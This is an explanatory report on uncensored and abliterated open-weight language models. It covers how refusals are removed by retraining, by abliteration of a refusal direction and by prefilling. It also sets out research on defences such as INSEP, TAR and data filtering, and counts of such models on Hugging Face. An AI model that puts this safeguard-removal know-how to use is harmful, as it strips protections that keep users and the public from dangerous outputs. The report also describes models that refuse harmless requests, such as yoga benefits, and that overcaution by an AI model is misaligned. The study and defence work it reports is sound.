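# Uncensored and abliterated versions of open-weight language models: what is known about them, and how model hubs treat them

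## What is an uncensored or abliterated model?

An uncensored model is a copy of a publicly released language model that someone has altered so that it stops refusing requests. Companies such as Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish language models that anyone can download, and they usually train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a bomb. Other people alter the downloaded files and post the result, most often on Hugging Face, a website that stores and distributes AI models. An abliterated model is an uncensored model whose refusals someone has removed by editing its internal numbers directly, without training it on new examples.

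Image generators also have uncensored versions, but they are a separate subject because people modify and run them differently. For this reason, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of modified language models on Hugging Face, covers only models that produce text.

### Weights, refusals and filters

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns a user's text into a response. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send in questions, or it can publish them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model with published weights an open-weight model. Many people say "open source" instead, which is usually inaccurate because developers seldom publish the training code and data too, and some attach conditions to the use of the weights, as Meta does with its Llama models.

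Publication is also permanent. The developer can delete its download page and a hosting site can delete its copy, but neither can delete the copies other people have downloaded.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training on example conversations turns it into a chat model that answers questions and follows instructions. During this later training, the developer also teaches the model to decline requests that it treats as harmful, a behaviour called refusal. Like everything else the model learns, refusal is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights also gets this built-in safeguard.

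A company that runs a model as a service usually adds system-level safeguards, including software that screens prompts and answers, checks on who is opening an account, and staff who look for patterns of abuse. These safeguards are separate from the model, so they are not included when somebody downloads it. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but whoever downloads them decides whether to run it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such external filters as trivial to disable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply once the weights are released. This conclusion has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, publishes the open-weight GLM models itself.

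10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of who makes and copies these models, defines uncensoring as the deliberate removal of a model's trained refusals. The definition excludes external filters. Someone running a model at home has no external filter, so the trained refusals are the only remaining safeguard.

### The kinds of derivative

A derivative is a model made by altering, merging or repackaging another model's weights. Most people make one for reasons unrelated to refusals, such as getting a model to write a minority language properly or draft contracts. The practice is very common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traced downloads on Hugging Face and found that models fine-tuned from another model (trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) account for 21% of those downloads. The makers of uncensored models use the same methods to reduce refusals.

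Retraining is the oldest of these methods. A chat model learns when and how to refuse from the refusals in its example conversations. Eric Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, describes taking a public set of such conversations, deleting the refusals and the answers he considered biased, and training a base model on the rest. His version never learned to refuse, so he didn't have to remove anything from a finished model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, distinguish this from training a model on harmful material to make it better at producing more. The shared label can hide this difference, which matters for risk because harmful training data may give a model new abilities, while deleting refusals only changes which requests it will answer.

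Abliteration removes refusals without using example conversations. Researchers found in 2024 that refusal depends on a recognisable pattern in a model's internal activity. Someone who locates this pattern can edit the weights so that the model no longer produces it. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, explains in CTC Sentinel (2026) that the term "abliteration" combines "ablation" and "obliteration". He adds that the removal is not always clean, and that abliterated models can perform measurably worse than the originals.

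Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Lin and colleagues describe it as attractive because it produces a model with several specialities without the maker having to collect training data. According to 10a Labs, merging is usually used with uncensored models to give a model without refusals some extra ability, such as better reasoning.

Quantised copies store each weight at lower precision, for example in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 or 32. They lose some accuracy, but they fit on a laptop or a gaming computer where the original would not. The people who make them normally don't try to change what the model refuses, so a copy is roughly as cautious or uncensored as the original. These copies are the main reason why a count of repositories (the separate entries on a hosting site) is so much higher than a count of distinct models.

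One model can belong to several of these kinds. Venice.ai, a commercial AI service, commissioned a modified version of a Mistral model. The developer who made this version combined retraining with direct editing of the weights, and 10a Labs found 73 compressed copies of it that other people had posted.

### Jailbreaks and base models

A jailbreak gets a forbidden answer from a model whose safeguards are still in place. The user disguises the request as a role-play scenario, writes it in cipher or, in an example from WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, phrases it as a poem. The weights don't change, so the next person who asks plainly will probably get a refusal, and a company that runs the model can patch the weakness once it learns of the trick. An uncensored model requires no trick because the change is in the file itself, and everyone who downloads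 the file gets it.

Studies disagree about whether to call base models uncensored. A base model has not been trained to refuse, but nobody has removed anything from it either. Lin and colleagues apply the word to any language model without proper content filtering and ethical safeguards, so their list includes Mistral's original 7-billion-parameter base model, which people had downloaded more than 19 million times. The older study *Malla* (2024) went purely by behaviour, using the label for any model that would generate any content without filtering. Two of the four models it listed were OpenAI models whose weights its researchers could not find publicly. 10a Labs count only models whose safety behaviour somebody has changed on purpose.

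The last definition is the most useful for judging what modification does. Under either of the others, a total for "uncensored models" includes both altered models and models their developers released uncensored, and a single popular base model can dominate the download figures.

### What "uncensored" can refer to

Nobody regulates the word "uncensored", and uploaders use it in different senses. It can mean that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests, such as those about weapons or malware, or that it will write sexual content. Much of the early demand was for the latter. Hartford's reasons for making such models include erotic role-play and novels with evil characters, and *Malla* notes that one model had a reputation as uncensored because it was good at role-play, including sexual and ethically dubious roles.

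The last sense of "uncensored" is political. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or deflect certain subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, and some people call a version that discusses them "uncensored". Hartford also complained that the chat models of the time had absorbed American popular culture and a progressive political slant from ChatGPT.

A model can be uncensored in one of these senses but not in the others. A version retrained to discuss Chinese history may still refuse questions about explosives, and a role-play model may never have been trained on questions about malware. The label alone is therefore weak evidence of danger. It is also a loaded word, because it presents a safety measure as censorship. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular refusal-removal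 tool, uses "censorship" in this way.

### What a hub shows

Model hubs are sites that host model files for download. Hugging Face is the largest, and others include Ollama and ModelScope. Each entry on a hub is a repository, which holds the model files and usually a model card, a page where the uploader describes the model. The hub also displays structured information such as the licence, upload date, descriptive tags, download count, and the parent model from which the uploader says the model derives.

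Nearly all of this information comes from uploaders, who leave a lot out. Lin and colleagues describe a model whose card did not mention safeguards. They inferred that it was uncensored because its declared training data was a set known for harmful content, and a later test confirmed their inference. 10a Labs also could not identify the original model for 777 of the 12,360 repositories in its collection.

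Download counts need the most care of the figures here because they only loosely measure how many people use a model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* lists their problems. Hugging Face counts downloads per repository and does not publish them per user, so one person who starts a fresh cloud machine every morning and downloads the same model each time adds to the total daily. Conversely, a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Some repositories have no visible count.

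Some original developers also gate their repositories, which means that users must log in, accept conditions or get approval before downloading. Gating applies only to that repository, so a copy or derivative posted by a third party need not be gated.

### Two kinds of test

A model that can do something dangerous may still refuse to do it on request, so its abilities and its safeguards need separate tests. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do when it tries, while a safeguard evaluation measures whether the model's refusals, or the filters around it, stop someone who wants to misuse it.

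In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government testing bodies, evaluated the capabilities and safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Hadley summarises the joint evaluation in CTC Sentinel. In the capability test, a simulated cyberattack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. The evaluators also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. They tested the version that Moonshot was running as a service, before the company published the weights.

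Removing refusals makes the safeguard result obsolete, because the safeguard is gone. The capability result may still largely hold, provided the model answered as well as it could during the test. This condition matters because a refusal gets a low score that reveals little about the model's knowledge.

Safeguard tests of modified models usually report a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. In a pilot that Hadley's organisation ran on 27 models, 15% of all responses opened with a warning or a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, so the rate depends a good deal on how graders classify such answers. A high rate also does not show that the answers are any good, because a recipe that does not work still counts as compliance.

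### From 2023 to 2026

The first wave of uncensored models came in 2023. Open chat models of that period, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, were trained on answers written by OpenAI's models, and they learned to refuse from the refusals in those answers. Hartford and other hobbyists removed the refusals from such data and trained models on what remained. By July, The New York Times had reported on volunteers and independent programmers releasing chatbots without the large companies' guardrails, according to a summary by the First Amendment Coalition.

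This was still slow work that required data and rented hardware. The 2024 finding about refusal by Andrew Arditi and colleagues offered a way around the training, but people still had to understand a language model's internals to use it. That changed in November 2025, when a free program that automates abliteration began circulating. It accounted for more than half of the new uncensored models that 10a Labs found from that month. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop could now do what had been a job for a senior data scientist. He was presumably referring to smaller models, since the largest open-weight models need far more computing power even to run. Hadley notes, though, that refusal removal has worked on a model with a trillion parameters.

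By 2026, people could use an uncensored model without downloading it. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that runs modified versions of models such as GLM-5.3 on its own servers and sells access through a web page, mainly for security testing. The company also offers a moderation layer that lets customers add their own guardrails to the modified models.

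## Why can refusal be removed while the model's knowledge stays?

A chat model acquires nearly all of its knowledge before it learns to refuse. Experiments since 2024 suggest that refusal training adds a tendency to decline certain requests and mostly leaves the dangerous knowledge in place rather than overwriting it. Someone who removes that tendency therefore gets a model that knows about as much as it did before.

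### The 2024 finding

While a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a concept, such as the topic or language of a text, corresponds to a fixed pattern in those numbers, which is stronger for some prompts than for others. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a pattern behind refusal in 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. In every model, they found one pattern, or feature, that largely controlled whether the model refused.

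The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers suppressed the refusal feature, refusals fell sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. When they strengthened it, the models began to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. The second test matters because a model might also stop refusing if it were merely damaged.

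Removing refusal barely changed the models' scores on most standard exams. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, compared with 79.9% before the change. On mathematical word problems, it scored 90.8%, compared with 91.2% before. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

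Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and warn that it may not hold for larger or later models. They also don't know what the feature represents. It might be "harm" or "danger", which then leads the model to refuse.

### Why the knowledge survives

Unlike retraining, abliteration gives the model no answers to learn from. If an abliterated model correctly answers a question that it used to refuse, the substance of that answer must have been in the weights already. Good MMLU scores don't show that dangerous knowledge survives, because MMLU doesn't test subjects like bomb-making. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) also conclude from their own experiments that models learn a great deal of harmful knowledge in their initial training, and that safeguards added later can't easily remove it.

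For the same reason, removing refusal can't give a model knowledge it never had. A small model with a vague grasp of chemistry becomes more willing to answer chemistry questions, but its answers don't become more knowledgeable. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment that measured willingness and ability separately. Removing refusal raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on security tasks only rose from 0.46 to 0.50.

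Recognising a harmful request and refusing it also appear to be separate processes inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two points in a prompt. At the end of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, and just before the answer, by whether the model was going to refuse. The researchers then manipulated each pattern in turn and got opposite effects in a task they designed for the purpose, which is stronger evidence than the grouping alone.

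An abliterated model may therefore still register that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, 2025) measured the distance between a model's average internal state for harmful prompts and its average state for harmless ones. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, abliteration shrank this distance by 38%, so much of the distinction remained.

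### One feature or several?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the earlier claim that a single feature controls refusal. Using a more flexible search on Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found several features that each controlled refusal, including some that stayed unaffected when the researchers manipulated the others. They also found regions, which they call concept cones, in which any combination of a few basic patterns controls refusal. They argue that refusal has several distinct mechanisms.

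*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) widens the question to all the reasons a model might decline a request. The request may be harmful, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, or it may assume that the model has a body. The researchers derived a feature for each of 11 sets of prompts and compared the features. Typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, so they were different patterns.

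Yet whichever feature the researchers strengthened, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, in about the same proportion. The choice of feature mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification. Suppressing the safety feature sharply reduced safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the incomplete or impossible categories.

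These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found that a single dimension is enough to control safety refusals, although several different ones work about equally well. Even five dimensions together did not reliably control refusal in general. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as refusal and whether "one feature" means that only one exists or that one is enough. For safety refusals, one is often enough, at least in models without special defenses.

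*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a J.P. Morgan Chase study of defences against abliteration, describes an earlier defence that withstood the removal of a single feature but failed when an attack targeted several. Protecting only the best-known feature may therefore not be enough.

### Are newer models harder to modify?

Some people who remove refusals think model developers have made this harder since 2024. The developer of one automated tool reports that refusals were usually easy to remove from older models, but that standard abliteration is now badly inadequate for the latest generation. Young tested this claim in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. He applied three or four established methods that target refusal features, and one newer method that doesn't depend on finding such a feature. He then tested the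 modified models on 972 harmful prompts that he had not used to tune or select them. He counted removal as harder if the newer model still refused more of these prompts than the older one did after the same treatment.

The table gives the difference between the newer and the older release in percentage points. A positive number means the newer release refused more.

| Older and newer release | Unmodified | After feature-based removal (average) | After the newer method |
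|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Removal became harder only in some cases. The OLMo pair fits the claim best. The two original models refused about equally often, but the newer one kept far more of its refusals after feature-based removal. This was the only increase that clearly exceeded the variation between runs under both of Young's estimates of that variation. However, the newer method removed refusals about equally well from both OLMo models. In the Mistral pair, the newer original model refused considerably more often than its predecessor, but this difference disappeared after removal.

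Some of the other differences depend on the choice of prompts. Young compiled 200 of the 972 prompts himself, all requests for malicious code, and took the rest from public collections. The newer Gemma model's apparent resistance to feature-based removal came entirely from his own 200 prompts, on which the newer and older models differed by 49 points. On the public prompts, the newer model refused slightly less than the older one. One established method failed outright on the newer model, so testing only that method would have suggested strong resistance.

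These numbers are uncertain because Young ran each method only once on each of the eight larger models, and the process involves chance. When he repeated the runs on the two small Qwen models, the refusal rate changed significantly in all ten cases, typically by 9 points and once by 25. The 14-point difference in the last cell of the table fell to zero.

An automatic classifier, WildGuard, labeled responses as refusals or not, and no human checked its labels for the modified models. This is a particular concern for the OLMo result because WildGuard and OLMo come from the same developer and share some training prompts. However, a second classifier gave a similar figure for the OLMo pair, 32 points.

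The fixed budget is probably the largest limitation. Young gave each modification 100 automated attempts and accepted only results that stayed close to the original model by one measure. Of the eight publicly posted versions he tested for comparison, four refused less than his own best version of the same model. One public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for his best. His refusal rates therefore show what remains after a modest effort, and a determined person could lower them further.

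### Training refusals that are harder to remove

If abliteration works because refusal is concentrated in one place in the model, one possible defense is to spread it out. Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that the concentration comes from how models phrase refusals. Most refusals begin with the same few words, such as "I cannot provide", which could produce a compact pattern that is easy to find. The researchers wrote a new training set in which each refusal contains a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. For example, when asked how to spoof an email address for phishing, a model trained this way explains what email spoofing is, declines to help, and then says why.

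The training set held 4,289 harmful prompts with answers of this kind and 5,711 ordinary ones to keep the model useful. The researchers trained three small models on it, abliterated them and asked each 550 harmful questions. These models still refused between 91% and 97%, while abliterated versions of the ordinary models refused between 14% and 21%.

The defence lowered MMLU scores by only about one point in normal use. Abliteration damaged the defended models more than the ordinary ones. When abliterated, the defended Llama 2 model fell from 46.4% to 41.8% on MMLU, and about a tenth of its answers became incoherent. This side effect is welcome to a defender because the attacker gets a worse model.

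These numbers come only from models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters that were already old in 2025. Brugere and colleagues point out that the defence has been tested only against the attack it was designed to resist, and they left it out of their own comparison. Young, however, cites some independent support for the idea behind the defence. In one small OLMo model, more varied refusal openings made removing a single feature less effective.

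Other defences simulate the attack during training, so that the model learns to refuse even without the usual feature. Young reports that one such defence, ReFAT, cut an attack's success rate from 53% to 10% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. ReFAT did much worse in a broader test by Brugere and colleagues, who applied seven defences, including their own, to eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and subjected them to five attacks. They scored each result on how little harm the attacked model did and how much of its usefulness survived. ReFAT scored worse than no defence on five of the eight models, and every other published defence they tested did so on at least two.

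Their scoring method explains part of this. A model that produces gibberish or refuses everything looks safe if harm is the only measure. One defended Llama model complied with almost no harmful requests but also refused 86% of harmless ones. Such a model could easily have passed for a success in earlier studies that reported only a harm score.

Brugere and colleagues propose a defence, INSEP, that removes the signal abliteration depends on. Attackers find the refusal feature by looking for a difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. INSEP trains the model so that the two groups of activations overlap along that feature, while separate training targets keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. INSEP measures the separation between the groups as the squared distance between their averages divided by the sum of their variances, so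 shrinking all the activations doesn't lower the measured separation.

The INSEP defence scored an average of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for undefended models. Against a popular automated tool, Qwen2.5-7B had a harm score of 0.17 when defended and 0.85 when undefended.

There are reasons for caution, most of them stated in the paper. The same people designed INSEP and the contest. The attacks used prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training material, and none of them adapted its search to the defended model. The tests also excluded retraining on harmful examples, so a developer who used INSEP would still have to solve that problem.

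### Tamper-resistant training

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a training method, usually called TAR, meant to make safeguards in the weights hard to undo with further training. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to restricting knowledge about weapons and to refusing harmful requests. They reported that it was the first method to remain robust under the attacks they considered, and took this as evidence that tamper resistance is tractable.

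Kuo and colleagues tested it two years later, together with a similar method called SEAM, using attacks that don't retrain the model. They used abliteration and prefilling, where the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. With the safeguards in place, fewer than 10% of harmful requests succeeded without an attack, and between 16% and 97% succeeded with one, depending on the setting. Young reports higher success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, with abliteration succeeding 79 to 98% of the time against defences of this type and 99% of the time with no defence.

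TAR was built to stop retraining, so its failure against a different kind of attack doesn't refute the original claim. The failure still matters to anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because an attacker will choose whichever method works. Kuo and colleagues proposed an addition called ART, which simulates abliteration during training and can be combined with TAR. ART lowered the attacks' success in every setting, but no defence they tested brought it down to the level without an attack. In the comparison by Brugere and colleagues, ART used alone did worse than no defence on two of eight models.

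From this Kuo and colleagues conclude that really robust safety will require defences that eliminate harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusal.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering is an attempt to prevent a model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training text. The other defences all protect the model's tendency to refuse, so an attacker who defeats them gets access to knowledge the model already has. Removing the refusals from a filtered model makes it comply with dangerous requests, but it still lacks the knowledge to answer them. To make it dangerous, the attacker has to teach it the missing subject, which requires both the material and a good deal of training.

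*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested how much training that takes, using questions as a proxy for knowledge about biological threats. The filtered models resisted deliberate retraining for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and 300 million tokens (word fragments), roughly the text of two thousand books. Earlier studies of open-weight models appear to have used smaller amounts of adversarial retraining.

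The filtered models also still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after the researchers retrained them on ordinary Wikipedia text. This is useful because harmless retraining is common. The same retraining made circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content, less effective.

Filtering was the most resistant approach in all but one comparison. Attacks that manipulate a model's internal activity were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice tests, but not when the model had to complete the answer without seeing the options. Perhaps the model kept enough partial knowledge to recognise a right answer but not to produce one. Combining filtering with circuit breakers gave stronger protection.

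All of these attacks were part of the study that built the filtered models. The evidence for TAR in 2024 also came from its designers' own tests, before outsiders tried methods the designers had not planned for. There is better reason to expect filtering to hold up, since no edit can recover information that is absent from the weights, but that depends on how thoroughly the filter worked and how much the model can infer from the remaining training data.

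Filtering also has practical limits that the other defences don't share. Developers have to filter the data before the longest stage of training, so it can't help with models that are already public. It works better for subjects with a fairly distinct literature, such as dangerous biology, than for hacking, where much of the relevant skill is ordinary programming. It also affects only what the model learns in training. A user who already has a dangerous document can paste it into the prompt, and a model without refusals will use it.

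## How many such models are there, and who makes them?

Counts of uncensored language models on Hugging Face range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000. The low figure covers only models from which somebody removed the refusals, while the high figure consists mostly of copies that other people made of those models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that Hugging Face held 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, so even the high figure is less than half of one percent of the total. The share among language models must be larger, because the total includes image generators, speech recognisers and other models that don't write text.

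Some counts cover only abliterated models. WXXI News reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of these, up from about 600 in 2024. In September, NCITE (2026) reported that the number had risen from none in 2023 to more than 5,000. NCITE is a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that works with the US Department of Homeland Security. Its figure is compatible with WXXI's, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at it.

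| Source | Counted up to | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Originals, copies, merges and some releases that nobody altered |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | 8,608 | Text models that matched a list of search words, copies included |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 harmful training datasets |
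| WXXI News | May 2026 | over 6,000 | Abliterated models only |
| NCITE | September 2026 | over 5,000 | Abliterated models only |

### Why the counts differ

The three larger studies all relied heavily on searching Hugging Face for keywords, but each used different ones. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University searched repository names, tags and model cards for terms such as "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unsafe" and "roleplay". A model built for role-play may still refuse everything the original model did, and the study's filters didn't exclude such models because they only removed models that don't generate text.

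10a Labs searched for 43 terms that strongly suggest refusal removal and 12 that do so only in context, including Chinese and Japanese terms. It also collected everything that 15 prolific producers had posted, whatever its name. The company then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates into originals, copies, merges, datasets and false hits, and GPT-5 rejected 30% of them. The percentage may be different for Sokhansanj's list of words, but it suggests that his 8,608 repositories include a fair number of ordinary models. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the 10a Labs total also has an unknown error.

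Copies affect the totals more than search words do. They make up 66% of the repositories that 10a Labs found and about 75% of those that Lin and colleagues found. Sokhansanj didn't count copies separately, but at least 54% of the repositories he found contained files in a format that is designed for home computers and mostly used for quantised copies.

The figure of 6,000 abliterated models almost certainly includes copies too. 10a Labs found 3,471 originals of every kind by early March 2026, and at the rate people were then producing them, there would have been little more than 4,000 by May. Lin and colleagues counted 548 abliterated models in July 2025, but they put compressed copies of abliterated models in a separate category for compression. They also found three times as many retrained models as abliterated ones. WXXI News cites NCITE research that found abliterated models were in the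 majority by 2026, which is plausible because the automated tool for making them appeared between the two studies.

The studies also cover different periods. 10a Labs left out everything posted before January 2024, including the first wave of uncensored models. Lin and colleagues went back to March 2022, when the first 36 models on their list appeared. Some of these were early releases such as GPT-J, which count as uncensored only under the study's broad definition. Sokhansanj stopped collecting data two months before the automated tool came into use.

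None of these totals covers other hubs such as ModelScope, private repositories or files that people share from their own servers.

### Finding models that do not announce themselves

A word search misses any uncensored model whose uploader avoided the usual words. Testing every model instead would take too long. Lin and colleagues put the number of language models on Hugging Face at over 700,000 in June 2024 and estimated that each takes at least ten minutes to install. At that rate, one machine would need more than 13 years just to install them all.

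They instead judged each model by the parent model and training datasets named on its model card. One of their examples was a retrained version of Mistral's original base model. Its maker had used three datasets from which somebody had deliberately removed the safety-related content, so the new model probably doesn't refuse either.

Lin and colleagues built a program that applies this reasoning to thousands of models at once. It uses a network in which every model and dataset is a point, with an arrow from each parent to whatever people made from it by retraining, merging, compressing or copying. The researchers first used the uploaders' descriptions to label 1,218 of the models as uncensored and 1,218 as having safety training, and also labelled 171 datasets.

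The program turns the information on each card into a list of numbers. It then calculates a new list for each point as a weighted sum of its neighbours' lists. It learns the weights from the labelled examples, giving more weight to more informative neighbours. It uses the new list to estimate the probability that the model is uncensored.

The program correctly classified 98.9% of the labelled models that the researchers had held back from training, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching and 85.4% for a language model that read each card separately. Most of the program's mistakes came from misleading or missing cards. It labelled Meta's Llama-3.2-1B uncensored because the card contains a warning about risky output, and it missed a model with "uncensored" in its name because the card had no description or links.

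The 98.9% probably overstates how well the program finds uncensored models that aren't labeled as such. Of the 1,218 uncensored examples, 866 came from models that their uploaders had tagged as uncensored, and the rest came from a public directory of such models. The test therefore mostly used models that were openly identified as uncensored.

The program also sorted only candidates that the researchers had already collected. Of the 17,104 candidates, 15,732 came from a search for 15 words such as "uncensored", "NSFW" and "lewd". Others came from searches for well-known model names, the directory, and the websites of services that seemed to use uncensored models. The study is good evidence that links can settle doubtful cases, but it doesn't measure how many unlabelled models are among the hundreds of thousands that the researchers never collected.

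Lin and colleagues checked some of the results by testing the models. They picked 12 models made by each of four methods, added the parent models, and gave each one 55 harmful requests. They concluded that all 84 models the program had labelled uncensored were in fact uncensored.

### Who makes them

At least 1,055 accounts had posted an original uncensored model by March 2026, according to 10a Labs. Of these, 61% posted only one, while 22 accounts produced 31% of all originals.

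Among the busiest producers, one has posted 192 originals, mostly made from Chinese models. Another used the automated tool on 72 model families in 79 days, and a third has been retraining models on data without refusals since January 2024. Producers are mostly separate from the people who repackage models for home computers, and only 24% do both.

Little is publicly known about who makes these models, since uploaders don't have to identify themselves. Sokhansanj judged from repository names that most uploaders are individuals or small teams. Lin and colleagues also found companies that had posted several series of uncensored models designed for offensive cybersecurity, which involves breaking into computer systems.

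People posted about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the automated tool was released, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

Models made with the tool don't account for the whole increase. They were about 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the four and a half months, people made about 155 originals a month by other means, above the earlier average of 89. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, because 21% of all originals carry no sign of how they were made and another 17% show only that they are abliterated.

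An average over 22 months also doesn't show any growth during that time. Lin and colleagues found that new uploads of uncensored models, copies included, rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, so production might have kept rising without the tool. However, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that growth was slowing by the late summer of 2025, perhaps because fewer notable base models were coming out. The sudden jump a few months later is hard to explain without the tool.

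People who used the tool also made more models, an average of 4.6 each, compared with 3.5 for people who used an older software library for abliteration and 2.1 for those who retrained models on data without refusals. Just under half of the tool's users stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75% of people who used retraining methods. Convenience probably explains part of this, but people who already plan to modify many models also have the most reason to choose an automated tool.

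### Which models they start from

Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are the most common starting points. 10a Labs found that 57% of the modified models derive from Western developers' models and 38% from Chinese developers' models. Llama accounts for 52% of the Western group, Google's Gemma for 17% and Mistral for 15%, while Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese group. Llama and Qwen therefore each make up about 30% of the whole collection, Gemma about 10% and Mistral about 9%. All other Chinese families, including DeepSeek and GLM, make up about 8% combined.

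Older collections contain more Llama models. Llama accounts for 51% of the repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* and 53% of the models whose type Lin and colleagues could read from a configuration file. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the technical labels these studies used don't always distinguish Meta's own models from those that other developers built on Llama's published design.

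In the first quarter of 2024, 1% of the new repositories that 10a Labs found were based on Chinese models. That share rose to 55% by the second quarter of 2025 and has since moved between 43% and 51%. The counts include copies and merges, so the Chinese share of new originals may be different.

Sokhansanj found a similar change. Qwen's share of the repositories he studied rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, and Gemma's rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that people found Phi's refusals harder to remove, but the figures would look the same if they had simply lost interest in Phi.

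Chinese models seem to be less common among uncensored models than among derivatives in general, so their growth doesn't show that people who remove refusals prefer them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked derivatives of about 1,500 leading open-weight models, whatever the purpose of the change, and found that the share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The comparison with 10a Labs's figures is rough, because the report identified derivatives by the parent model that each uploader declared and left out copies repackaged for home computers.

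10a Labs also attributes the change to availability. The producer with 192 originals took 61% of its source models from Chinese families, but two other prolific producers took 83% and 69% of theirs from Western families.

Most of the source models are small. In the 10a Labs collection, 41% of entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection is about 8 billion, small enough to fit on a mid-range gaming graphics card. Small models are also popular in general, and those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. The typical uncensored model is therefore much less capable than the largest open-weight releases.

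### What the download figures show

A few accounts receive most of the downloads. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the top 20 of 1,303 accounts received 85.8% of the tracked downloads, and the top five received 60.6%. The top account, which mainly repackages other people's models, received 21.5%. The paper's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, but this must be a mistake, because 5% would be 65 accounts, and their share can't be smaller than that of the top 20.

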